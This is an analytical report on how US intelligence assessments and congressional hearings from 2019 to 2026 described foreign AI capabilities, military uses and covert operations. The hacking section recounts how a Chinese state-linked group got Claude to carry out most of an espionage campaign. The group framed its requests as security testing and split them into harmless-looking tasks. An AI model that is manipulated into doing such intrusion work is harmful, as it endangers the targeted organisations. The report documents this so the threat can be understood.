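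That list of Chinese strengths omits chips. ODNI had just explained that the most advanced AI depends on them, so the omission may reflect an unstated judgment that China was short of them, or it may be an oversight. The list also omits private companies, which is odd because they had built most of the models in the 2025 boom.

ODNI's 2026 assessment omits what it told Congress in 2025 about the companies that were world leaders in surveillance technology, the boom, theft, and how it judged the PLA planned to use language models. In 2025 ODNI also described Russian AI applications as "nascent" and noted closer technical cooperation with China, but the 2026 pages on Russia don't mention AI.

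The analysts probably hadn't changed their minds about any of this, or at least the missing sentences don't show that they had. The whole 2026 edition is milder about China. ODNI wrote that Beijing was prioritising "a productive, stable economic relationship" with the United States, and warned in the foreword against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens Americans. Given that change in tone, the AI section would probably have lost its sharper lines about China whatever Chinese laboratories had been doing.

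The 2026 assessment also mentions China's AI once outside the technology chapter, in the pages on Asia. ODNI wrote there that China will "likely" keep working to maintain US dependence on Chinese supplies such as critical minerals, while speeding up its efforts to reduce its own dependence on the United States in areas "such as semiconductors and AI". This is the edition's only judgment touching Chinese AI that carries a probability word. It is also the closest ODNI came that year to describing a Chinese weakness in AI, because it implies that China still depends on American AI to some degree.

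### Reading the 2030 judgment

The 2021 edition said China wanted to lead in "various emerging technology fields" by 2030. The passages on China and technology in the 2024 edition gave no date for China's AI ambitions. In 2025 ODNI restored the 2030 date, but only for AI. Beijing's published timetable had not changed since 2017, so the date's return reflects what ODNI chose to emphasise rather than new plans in China.

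In 2025, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy", and gave its purpose as taking America's place as the "most influential AI power by 2030". "Almost certainly" means odds of 95 percent or more, but it applies only to the existence of the strategy. The 2030 date is part of the strategy's goal. An analyst could have signed this sentence whether they thought China's chance of overtaking the United States by 2030 was one in ten or nine in ten.

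China's cabinet had published a plan eight years earlier to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation. ODNI inferred from this goal that China wanted to displace the United States, which is a small step because there can be only one main centre. The few percent of doubt in ODNI's judgment presumably cover the chance that Chinese planning was less coordinated than it looks on paper, or was not aimed at the United States in particular.

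In 2026 ODNI wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030", dropping the earlier reference to a strategy and the phrase "almost certainly". Without a probability word the sentence reads as fact, so it is slightly more certain than before. But it also claims less, because a government can have an aim without an organised national programme for reaching it. The change doesn't show that US intelligence had become less sure that China would win, because "almost certainly" had never applied to China's chances.

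The goal that ODNI attributes to China also changed, from becoming the "most influential AI power" to becoming the "global AI leader". If the best model at the end of 2030 is American but most companies in Asia and Africa use free Chinese ones, China could reasonably claim to be the most influential AI power. Whether it would also be the global AI leader depends on what "leader" means, and ODNI has defined neither term. Anyone checking in 2030 whether China achieved the goal ODNI attributed to it will therefore have to choose an edition and a definition.

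Congress also can't use the judgment to tell whether China was getting closer to its goal, though it is useful for understanding Beijing's intentions. ODNI could have written that China aims to lead by 2030 whether Chinese AI had nearly caught up between March 2025 and March 2026 or had fallen further behind.

### What the press made of it

Four news outlets covered the 2025 sentence without turning it into a prediction of Chinese victory, which was the obvious risk. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* described China as "seeking to displace the US as the top AI power by 2030", which omits the strategy and the probability but makes clear that this was a goal. However, the article puts the goal at the end of a list of things China can already do, such as striking the United States with conventional weapons and compromising its infrastructure, so a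 quick reader could mistake it for an existing capability.

The news site Nukta ran a Reuters story with nearly the same sentence under the title *China poses threat to US*. Above the story, Nukta wrote in its summary that China "aims to lead the world in AI by 2030", which is very close to what ODNI wrote a year later. The resemblance is probably not the result of copying, but it shows how far the official wording had moved towards an ordinary newspaper paraphrase.

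The South Korean Asia Business Daily's *US Intelligence Agencies* made the opposite error. ODNI judged that China almost certainly has a strategy, but the article's English headline refers only to the "Possibility of AI National Strategy Development". Translation may be to blame, since the phrase is awkward in English. The headline applied the doubt to the strategy, as ODNI had, but greatly overstated it. Pardafas avoided the problem by quoting the whole sentence.

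The military news site Defense One (2026) discussed the 2025 edition in its March 2026 coverage of the new one. It quoted the phrases about the national-level strategy and the most influential AI power, but left out "almost certainly". It also cited the 2026 edition's statement that armies had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting. Its account of Russia was less precise. It described the 2025 edition as concerned with Moscow's "pioneering" use of AI on the battlefield, while ODNI had called Russia's applications "nascent". Both words could be accurate, but they give quite different impressions of how worried the agencies were.

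### How large is the American lead?

The table compares the three recent editions with the earlier ones. The fourth column distinguishes descriptions of the present, judgments of intent, judgments of capability and forecasts.

| Edition | Where AI appears | Key phrase on China | Kind of statement | Size of US lead stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Section on emerging technologies | None; a "global race" with no country named | Forecast about AI worldwide | No; overall technology lead said to be shrinking |
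| 2020 | No public edition | – | – | – |
| 2021 | Technology section | "primary strategic competitor", in technology generally | Description of the present | No; lead "increasingly challenged" |
| 2022 | Technology section, without China | None on AI | – | No |
| 2023 | End of China chapter; technology section | "rapidly expanding and improving" | Description of the present | No |
| 2024 | Four parts of China chapter; technology section | "already world leaders", in four fields | Capability | No |
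| 2025 | China and Russia chapters | "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" | Intent | No; a lead is implied |
| 2026 | Technology chapter; one mention under Asia | "most capable competitor" | Capability (a ranking) | No; a lead is stated |

The last column changes least. The 2025 edition only implied that the United States led, by referring to China displacing it. In 2026 ODNI stated the lead more clearly, referring to "the leading position of the U.S. in AI innovation". But no edition estimates how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, whether in months or in points on a test. The 2026 AI section contains no quantities, and its only date, apart from a reference to the 21st century, is 2030.

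ODNI does give numbers on other subjects. In the same 2026 edition, it projected that the missiles able to threaten the US homeland would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. In 2025, it specified how far Russia lagged in chipmaking, reporting that the country's few manufacturers had mastered production only down to 65 nm and hoped to mass-produce 28 nm chips by 2030.

Such a statement lets readers check later assessments against it, as they could with China's space programme. In 2024 ODNI repeated its forecast that China would probably be "world-class" in nearly all space technology by 2030, and a year later it reported that China had already got there. "World-class" is a loose standard, and the drafters may have applied it more generously the second time. But a member of Congress who had kept the 2024 edition could see that the agencies now thought China was about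 five years ahead of their forecast, and could ask them why.

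## What have intelligence officials told Congress about foreign AI?

Around the time each assessment comes out, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) answer questions about it in Congress. Members can ask about things the written text leaves out, such as how far Chinese AI trails American AI and how fast it is catching up, but they have little time. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2026 that his committee has one public hearing a year with these witnesses, though it sees them several times in private. At that hearing, each senator had seven minutes, according to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee also holds its own threat hearing, and has questioned Avril Haines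 and the DIA director, Jeffrey Kruse, at one.

Statements at these hearings carry different weight depending on who makes them. The director reads an opening statement on behalf of all the agencies. Officials answer questions on the spot, in their own words, and no other agency checks the answers first. Senators also make claims, often while asking a question, and a witness who answers without disputing the claim has not confirmed it.

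### 2019: a senator names China

The 2019 written assessment described a "global race" in AI without naming any country. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2019), the chairman, Richard Burr, said that deepfakes, AI and billions of connected devices were coming. He asked Daniel Coats how the agencies could prepare for them while keeping up with their existing work.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat, said he had long expected China to become more liberal as it grew richer, but that it was now trying "by hook or by crook" to catch up with and surpass the United States, especially in fields such as AI, machine learning and biotechnology. He accused large Chinese technology companies of acquiring sensitive technology, copying it and taking market share from American firms with the state's help. He wanted the agencies to track where those companies were heading.

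Warner had access to classified briefings, but this was his own view, not a judgment of the intelligence community. It implies that the United States was ahead, since China still had to catch up, but doesn't indicate by how much.

Coats, who spoke next, did not mention AI in his passage on China, which covered intellectual property, Americans' personal data, advanced weapons and the South China Sea. The closest he came was to say that China was working over the long term "to match or overtake our superior global capabilities", which could include AI but may refer only to other capabilities.

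### March 2025: 26 seconds on generative AI

The first hearings after DeepSeek released R1, on 25 and 26 March 2025, included little about technology. The day before the Senate session, The Atlantic reported that senior officials had accidentally added its editor to a group chat on Signal, a messaging app, where they were discussing air strikes on Yemen. Tulsi Gabbard and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, were both in the chat. CSIS's *What Happened at the Trump Administration’s Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?* notes that three of the five witnesses were new political appointees, and that Gabbard and the FBI director, Kash Patel, had never testified at a worldwide threats hearing.

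In her opening statement to the Senate, Gabbard said that China "aims to compete" in several important industries, including AI, older types of chip, biomanufacturing, genetic sequencing and medical supplies. She said Beijing's strategy had given it "a leading position in many parts of these sectors". For AI, the written assessment makes such a claim only about a few fields, such as voice and image recognition.

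She probably didn't mean that China led in AI. The reasons she gave were subsidies, large-scale production, low costs and weak regulation, which apply better to making drug ingredients than to training language models. Her only example was new drug approvals. But a listener could easily have thought AI was one of the sectors China led. Before the House committee the next day, she kept the list of industries but dropped the sentence about leading positions, as Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 2* shows.

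The phrase "aims to compete," used in both opening statements, was much weaker than the written text. There, ODNI judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This was the main judgment about Chinese AI, and it did not come up at the hearings.

Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, asked the only question in the Senate session that drew an answer about Chinese AI. He quoted the assessment's statement that China wants to become a science and technology superpower and surpass the United States, then asked what China was doing toward that goal that directly affected ordinary Americans. Gabbard began with Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure, then said that China was "experiencing a boom in their generative AI capability" and "competing very heavily against our own AI capabilities", according to Rev's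 transcript, *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*. She added that AI would spread through every sector of society in both countries. Her remarks on AI lasted 26 seconds in a session of just over two hours, according to the transcript's time stamps.

Gabbard's remarks went slightly further than the written text, which covered only the number of Chinese models. She described a boom in capability and heavy competition with American AI, which suggests that some of the models were good. She did not say how good they were or whether the gap with American AI was closing.

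The difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, since she was speaking off the cuff and the wording comes from Rev, a commercial transcription company. Rev's transcript contains errors, including attributing Senator Mark Kelly's questions to Angus King. Official records take longer to appear. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024), the record of the March 2024 session, bears a production stamp from August 2025, 17 months later.

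Young then summed up what he had heard, saying the United States was vulnerable to cyberattacks and to China's use of AI for misinformation, "increasingly into the physical realm". Gabbard had not mentioned misinformation. Young may have taken it from the written assessment, which covers Chinese military interest in using language models for deception. He turned straight to Ratcliffe without giving Gabbard a real chance to respond, so the remark should count as Young's.

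He asked Ratcliffe what the next point of technological friction with China would be after Huawei and TikTok, and what Congress should look out for. Ratcliffe said he could answer more fully in the closed session, but pointed to quantum computing, quantum sensing and the need "to stay ahead of China on the technological curve" in those areas. His not choosing AI is a little surprising, two months after R1. Perhaps he took "next" literally and thought that friction over AI had already arrived. His answer was one director's opinion, and although "stay ahead" implies a US lead in quantum technology, he wasn't comparing the two countries on AI.

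No one mentioned DeepSeek by name in the open Senate or House session. Of the 15 senators who asked questions, only Young raised Chinese AI. None of the 23 House members who asked questions raised it.

The Signal affair explains some of this. Rick Crawford, who chaired the House hearing, complained that it had taken up most of the Senate's time. Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, told the witnesses that she had prepared questions about bioterrorism and biosecurity but no longer had time for them. But many Republicans spent little or no time on Signal, and they didn't ask about Chinese models either. They asked instead about a surveillance law due for renewal, drug cartels, border crossings and Chinese purchases of land near military bases. It seems more likely that few members of either party considered foreign AI models a matter for this hearing. Both committees went on to closed sessions, where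 DeepSeek may well have come up.

### March 2026: what Gabbard left out

A year later, Gabbard's prepared opening statement to the Senate differed on AI from the version she read out.

The prepared text, which ODNI (2026) marked "unclassified", calls China "the most capable competitor in this field" and says it aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. Both points match the written assessment. The next sentence, oddly, begins "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." and goes on to warn that using AI at scale poses risks.

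This sentence is most likely missing a "not". It makes much better sense if it means that even if China does *not* completely overtake the United States, widespread use of AI will bring dangers. Read literally, it is the most dramatic line about Chinese AI in the testimony, because ODNI seems to contemplate total defeat and then move on to a general remark about adoption. Even if no word is missing, the clause is conditional and doesn't estimate how likely China is to overtake the United States, so it is poor evidence that the agencies expected to lose.

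Gabbard didn't read that clause aloud. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she told the Senate Intelligence Committee only that "the IC assesses that China is the most capable competitor" in AI. She also left out the 2030 aim but kept the warning about using AI at scale.

Gabbard's prepared text also said that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. She instead told the committee that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. On AI, though, there is no sign that the agencies had changed their minds. The 2030 aim was in the assessment they published that day, and Bizz Buzz's *China eyes AI dominance, Taiwan leverage* (2026) quotes Gabbard giving it to the House committee the next day, although the outlet may have been working from a prepared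 text rather than from what she said aloud.

| Occasion | Gabbard on China's AI | Compared with that year's written assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 25 March 2025, opening | "aims to compete"; leads in "many parts" of a group of industries that includes AI | Weaker on China's aims; vaguer and possibly stronger on its position |
| Senate, 25 March 2025, answer to Young | A boom in generative AI "capability"; "competing very heavily" | Slightly stronger |
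| House, 26 March 2025, opening | "aims to compete" | Weaker |
| Senate, 18 March 2026, prepared text | "most capable competitor"; aims to lead by 2030 | Same, apart from the clause about being overtaken |
| Senate, 18 March 2026, as delivered | "most capable competitor" | Weaker, without the 2030 aim |
| House, 19 March 2026, as Bizz Buzz reported it | Aims to lead by 2030 | Same |

Gabbard also made it clearer in 2026 whose views she was presenting. She reminded viewers that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and "not my personal views or opinions". She added "the IC assesses" to many sentences that lacked it in the prepared text, including the one ranking China in AI, which makes that ranking a coordinated judgment. Her 2025 remark about heavy competition was a reply to a senator, and nothing in it shows that the agencies had agreed on the wording.

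Gabbard's statement was somewhat stronger than the written assessment on the dangers of AI itself. ODNI had written that humans must keep control of the machines. Gabbard spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She didn't attribute these machines to China or any other country.

Neither version of Gabbard's statement names a Chinese AI model or company, or estimates how far China is behind. Cotton and Warner did not mention AI in their opening remarks. Tucker, Klepper and Groves (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Gabbard, Ratcliffe and Patel testify on worldwide threats in Senate Intelligence hearing*, that Democratic senators pressed Gabbard about the ongoing US war with Iran.

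Members of Congress have been quicker to challenge other gaps in the assessments. In 2025 Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, asked who had decided to leave out climate change, which he said had appeared in all 11 previous reports. Gabbard answered that she had told her staff to focus on the most extreme and direct threats, and that she didn't recall giving an instruction about climate. In 2026 Warner said the assessment, for the first time since 2017, contained nothing about foreign attempts to influence American elections. He concluded that the agencies were no longer free to speak honestly about such attempts.

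Warner's conclusion is his own, but the exchange with King is direct evidence that a director's instructions affect what goes into the report. No one at the two open hearings in March 2025 asked Gabbard why that year's edition described a boom in Chinese AI without naming any models, though that question would have been just as reasonable.

### How much do the agencies know?

Ratcliffe gave Congress his view of how good US intelligence on China is, which the written assessments do not cover. At the House hearing in 2025, Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, asked him what the biggest gap in collection on China had been under the previous administration. He named human sources and the processing of openly available information.

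The second problem matters a good deal for AI because Chinese laboratories publish papers and release models that anyone can download. Analysts could learn a lot about these laboratories despite a shortage of secret agents, but not if they failed to read and sort the public material. Ratcliffe also told Wagner that the CIA had begun using AI to deal with this problem by summarising material from more than 225 languages in English.

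His criticism was partly political. He blamed his predecessors for treating China as a competitor rather than an adversary, and he had an obvious interest in describing problems he would now fix. He gave no example of something the agencies had missed. Still, an intelligence chief doesn't often tell an open hearing that his agency has been weak at handling public information about its main target.

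In March 2026, when Cotton invited him to tell the public about the CIA's successes, Ratcliffe said the agency's foreign intelligence collection had risen by 25 percent overall, by 100 percent on China and by 45 percent on "tech and AI".

These numbers are hard to interpret because Ratcliffe didn't give the starting figure or explain what the CIA was counting. If it was counting reports, a 45 percent rise could mean that the agency knew much more about foreign AI or only that it produced more reports. "Tech and AI" presumably also covers chips, quantum computing and countries other than China. A director answering a friendly question about successes is also unlikely to volunteer failures.

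If the figures reflect a real improvement, analysts had considerably more material for the 2026 assessment than for the 2025 one, yet the 2026 assessment contains less about Chinese AI. Either the new material stayed in classified reports, or it didn't change their view enough to alter the public text.

### The FBI and stolen technology

The FBI investigates economic espionage inside the United States, so its director is well placed to testify on whether China is stealing American AI. In 2019 Warner thanked Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, for helping to warn American businesses about Chinese efforts to acquire technology. In April 2021, at the hearing on Haines's first assessment, Wray told the Senate committee that the FBI had more than 2,000 investigations that led back to the Chinese government and was opening a new one about every ten hours.

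That number covers far more than AI. The FBI's China cases include hacking, military espionage, the harassment of dissidents and the theft of trade secrets from every kind of company. Many of these investigations never lead to a charge. The number indicates how busy the bureau was with China, but it doesn't measure how much AI technology China had taken, if any.

Patel was less forthcoming at the 2025 House hearing. When Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked him roughly how many counterintelligence cases were open, Patel said there were many and offered to give the exact number in the closed session. He told another member that foreign adversaries wanted "to exploit and steal our data" and that the bureau had put more resources into stopping them, but he didn't mention AI.

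Members of Congress raised most of the cases themselves: a soldier accused of passing defence information to people in China, students who had photographed naval sites or lied to investigators, another student suspected of shipping toxins to China, and a former aide to New York's governor charged with acting as a Chinese agent. None of these cases was about AI. US prosecutors had already charged a former Google engineer in March 2024 with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese firms, but no one mentioned that case at either open hearing in 2025.

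No one asked Patel about the written assessment's statement that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 percent of US economic espionage cases as of 2021. He was the right person to ask for a newer figure, or for the share of cases involving AI. Without those numbers, the public testimony is much stronger evidence for the general claim that China steals technology than for any particular claim about AI.

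It is also unclear how hard the FBI was still looking for AI theft. In 2025, Stacey Plaskett, a Democratic delegate, asked Patel about reports that he planned to break up the bureau's intelligence work. He said he intended to "reprioritize" its counterintelligence and cyber work towards violent crime and national security. That could mean putting more effort into catching spies, or moving the people who catch them to ordinary crime. A year later, Warner said the bureau had cut more than $500 million from its budget, with some of the largest cuts in cyber work and counterespionage. If he was right, the FBI may find fewer cases of AI theft in the coming years even if the amount of theft stays the same.

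## What did US agencies say about military and covert uses of AI, and what followed?

Judgments about foreign armies, hackers and propagandists should be easier to check than judgments about ambition, because armies publish tenders, soldiers recover crashed drones, and chatbot companies can see some of the people misusing their products. This evidence supports the general direction of most of what ODNI wrote about military and covert uses of AI, but ODNI left several of the best-documented cases out of its public assessments.

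### Chinese military AI

In the 2024 edition, ODNI wrote that the PLA "is researching various applications for AI", such as missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. This is a weak claim, because every large military was researching these things in 2024. In the same paragraph, ODNI made the stronger claim that the PLA was "developing and deploying" technology to handle information "at scale and machine speed" so that commanders could plan and act faster. "Deploying" implies that some units already had the technology, but ODNI didn't say what it was or how much of it was AI.

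The 2025 edition omits the sentence about missiles and targets. Its pages on China's armed forces cover ships, missiles and electronic warfare, and the only mention of AI in weapons is the phrase "intelligent weapons" in a list of Chinese interests. The equivalent pages in the 2026 edition don't mention AI. That left members of Congress with little more than one sentence from a two-year-old edition on how AI might affect a war over Taiwan.

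Public testimony from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which specialises in foreign armed forces, has been no more precise. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency told Congress that advances in AI, robotics, computing, materials and biotechnology "will augment our potential adversaries' military and technological capabilities", but didn't name a weapon or a date. It singled out China and Russia for their progress in space and cyberspace, not AI.

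The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, has far more detail. The Defense Department writes it under a separate law, and the National Intelligence Council doesn't coordinate it among the agencies, so it isn't an IC product. But the DIA belongs to both the Defense Department and the IC, so when the Pentagon and ODNI agree about the PLA, they may be relying on the same evidence.

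The Pentagon reports use a Chinese military term, "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese strategists describe three stages of military modernisation. Mechanisation gives an army tanks, ships and aircraft, informatisation connects them through networks, and intelligentisation uses AI to help run the whole force. In such a war, software would sort through sensor data, suggest plans and steer uncrewed weapons, and the side that could decide faster would have the advantage. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon.

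The Pentagon's account became more specific over time. The 2019 report mainly treated AI as one of several technologies with military potential in which China wanted to lead. By 2021 the Pentagon was describing intelligentized warfare as the PLA's vision of future conflict. In 2022 it described a newer PLA concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI and large datasets help find weak points in US forces so that Chinese units can jointly strike them. The December 2025 edition covers uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. It also states that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading US ones during 2024, a comparison the ATAs don't make.

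All of this describes what the PLA wanted. Contracts are better evidence of what it was buying, and researchers at CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contract awards in China from 2023 and 2024. A notice shows that someone in the Chinese armed forces or defence industry was prepared to pay for a product, but not that the product worked. The most sensitive purchases are presumably never made public.

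DeepSeek's models offer a more direct test, because the PLA can run open-weight models on its own computers without anyone's permission. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, and reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's rival family of models. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks autonomously. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records existed.

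Reuters found a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that they said would take human planners 48 hours. That speed doesn't show that the assessments were good, and the PLA has few ways to check, since it has not fought a major war since 1979. In 2024, ODNI judged that China's lack of recent combat experience "probably would weaken the PLA's effectiveness". It didn't apply this to AI, but software that advises commanders depends on realistic data at least as much as the commanders do.

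The 2024 judgment was correct but too cautious, because by early 2025 Chinese military bodies and arms companies had moved beyond research to buying and exhibiting AI products. Public records still don't show how many frontline units use these products, or how well.

ODNI's 2022 forecast that military AI would probably remain limited to great powers and wealthier states has held up less well. In 2026 ODNI wrote that uncrewed systems will make real-time surveillance and targeting "achievable for many militaries", particularly when combined with commercial satellite images and AI. By then Ukraine, one of Europe's poorest countries, was using cheap drones that could follow a target on their own after losing contact with the pilot. ODNI didn't acknowledge the change, though the 2022 forecast gave no time frame and may have been right for a while.

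The 2026 edition said that AI had influenced targeting "in recent conflicts" but didn't name any country either. The best-known cases at the time involved Israel, Ukraine and the United States itself. The statement is a fair observation about modern war, but it doesn't identify which potential adversaries could do the same.

### What the PLA "probably plans" to do with language models

ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025) makes the most specific judgment in the series about military use of generative AI. It states that the PLA "probably plans" to use language models to "generate information deception attacks, create fake news, imitate personas, and enable attack networks". "Enable attack networks" could refer to breaking into computer networks or to running networks of fake accounts.

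Published research can show whether Chinese military researchers work on such tools, even though outsiders can't see PLA plans. In June 2024, researchers including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that was meant to help analysts gather and process intelligence. They built it by taking an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, and training it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. ChatBIT shows that the PLA was adapting language models for its own work, but not that it planned to deceive anyone with them.

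The evidence of Chinese work on false personas is better, though it concerns other organisations. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents describe a system for producing realistic online personas that adapt their messages to their audience, and indicate that GoLaxy had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. They also connect the company's work to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running such operations, and the researchers had no proof that it had used the system in the United States.

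US prosecutors have tied part of Spamouflage, the largest known Chinese propaganda network, to China's police, the Ministry of Public Security. No one has shown that it is a PLA operation. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that people behind the network had used its models to write posts in several languages and to debug code.

ODNI's judgment therefore looks right about China but remains unproven about the PLA. It was also oddly tentative. It described a plan by one part of the Chinese state, but by March 2025 other Chinese propagandists had been using language models for at least a year, so the plan was not the most urgent thing to report. ODNI was more direct in the chapter's section on influence. It expected Beijing to use covert influence more often "as it fields AI to improve its capabilities and avoid detection", and reported that pro-China accounts in 2024 had used AI-generated news anchors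 and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion.

The 2024 edition had called this kind of activity "experimenting with generative AI". But Graphika, a company that studies online networks, had already found Spamouflage using the anchors in late 2022, in videos from an invented outlet called Wolf News. None of the videos it identified had more than 300 views.

### Hacking, and a case that ODNI left out

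In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used language models to research targets, translate documents, fix code and draft phishing messages. The companies found no major attack that depended on the models and described the benefit to the hackers as limited.

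In November 2025, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, reported that two months earlier it had detected a spying campaign that used Claude. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had presented its requests to Claude as legitimate security testing and divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few key decisions in each operation.

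The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for others to verify its account. The account is still the strongest public evidence that a foreign state has used AI to carry out most of a hacking campaign.

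Four months later, ODNI's 2026 assessment called China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to US networks, but its cyber section doesn't mention AI in connection with any country. Its AI section states that AI "has the potential to" influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. That wording is odd because a US company had already publicly reported that AI was influencing cyber operations.

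Tulsi Gabbard went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate, saying that AI innovation "will likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain". Her example was an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort government, healthcare and emergency organisations and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a different Anthropic report, from August 2025, about a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private.

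Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the operation Gabbard had cited as "China-run". Neither Gabbard's published text nor Anthropic attributed it to any country. Defense One may have confused it with the November case, in which Anthropic did accuse China.

Gabbard had such an example, and ODNI has not explained why she didn't use it. The agencies may have been unable to confirm Anthropic's attribution, or may have preferred not to accuse China publicly while Washington was trying to improve relations. The omission also fits a wider pattern. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's broad account of the cyber landscape but argued that it "hedges on the most pressing threats", including specific operations then under way.

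British officials have been more willing than US agencies to forecast how AI will change hacking. The US documents give a general warning and cite one criminal case.

### Russia: poor in resources, early to the battlefield

ODNI's *ATA 2021 Unclassified Report* (2021) said that limited resources had forced Russia to concentrate its own research on a few technologies, including military AI. Russia has not produced a leading general-purpose model, but it has since applied this narrow focus in the war in Ukraine, putting small, specialised AI systems into cheap weapons and testing them in combat, which China has not been able to do.

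ODNI's 2025 assessment gave one example, reporting that Russia had "demonstrated the use of AI-enabled antidrone equipment" in its war in Ukraine. Later evidence supports that judgment, although "demonstrated" could describe anything from a single trial to routine use. Later that spring, Russian guards carried small interceptor drones called Yolka at the Victory Day events in Moscow. According to Russian accounts, these can home in on another drone without further help from the operator.

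Attack drones were the more worrying development. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could search for and choose targets by itself. The drone's computer used a chip module from the US company Nvidia, on a board from a Chinese firm. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Western parts in Russian weapons, but it had recovered the hardware and published pictures of it. Three months earlier, ODNI had judged that AI "probably will further hone Russian tactics and capabilities" for any future conflict with the United States or NATO. That forecast is about a war that hasn't happened, but the evidence from Ukraine so far supports it.

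The judgments about Russian deepfakes are less firm, and the 2024 edition contradicts itself slightly. In the Russia chapter, ODNI wrote that Russian influence agents "may use" generative AI, but in the technology section it wrote that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes" and was developing the ability to fool experts. It suggested that people in war zones and politically unstable countries might be among the most valuable targets. The 2025 edition called Russia's deepfakes "highly-capable".

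Neither edition gives an example. In the best-known Russian-linked deepfake of the war, a March 2022 video, Ukraine's president appeared to tell his troops to surrender. It was crude, and viewers quickly recognized it as fake. Fakes from Russia and elsewhere have improved since. No public case shows a Russian one fooling specialists for long, but Russia would presumably not publicize such a case.

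There is stronger evidence that AI has increased the quantity of propaganda than that it has improved the quality. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 accounts on the social network X that belonged to a Russian operation. The operators had used AI-assisted software to create fake personas, many of them supposedly American, and used them to post in support of Russian government aims. Researchers at Clemson University later studied DC Weekly, a site in a Russian-backed propaganda network, and found that its daily output more than doubled after it began using OpenAI's technology to rewrite articles.

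### Iran and North Korea

ODNI has hardly connected AI with Iran or North Korea, the other two countries it regularly treats as major adversaries. The chapters on them in the 2021 and 2025 editions don't mention AI, nor do the 2026 pages on them. These chapters deal mainly with missiles, nuclear programmes, proxies and theft, which are surely the greater dangers. Still, both countries were regularly using American AI by early 2025.

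In January 2025, seven weeks before the information cut-off for that year's threat assessment, Google published a detailed account of how state-linked hacking groups and groups running influence operations had used Gemini, its family of AI models. Iranian groups were the heaviest users among the hacking groups Google caught, and they accounted for about three-quarters of the use by influence groups. The Iranian influence groups used Gemini to research subjects, write and translate articles, and adjust the tone for different readers. Google found that Gemini saved these groups time but didn't give them new abilities.

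In an earlier operation, in December 2023, Iranian hackers interrupted streaming television services in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere and showed a fake news report about Gaza, read by an AI-generated presenter, according to Microsoft. ODNI could have mentioned this case in 2025, when it wrote that Iran "often amplifies its influence operations with offensive cyber activities", since the hackers did almost exactly that. In the next sentence, ODNI credited "U.S. private industry" with tracking Iranian campaigns, so it had no objection to using companies' findings.

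AI has helped North Korea with a fraud that ODNI does cover. Thousands of North Korean computer specialists take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their wages home. ODNI wrote in 2026 about these workers' "falsified credentials" and warned that their access from inside a company threatens even well-defended targets, but it didn't mention that AI had made the fraud easier.

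Google had found North Koreans using Gemini to draft cover letters and research jobs. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were relying on Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the work, including at large US companies. Some apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Previously, the scheme depended on years of specialist training, which limited how many people the government could send. If AI removes that limit, the threat ODNI described could grow faster than ODNI suggested.

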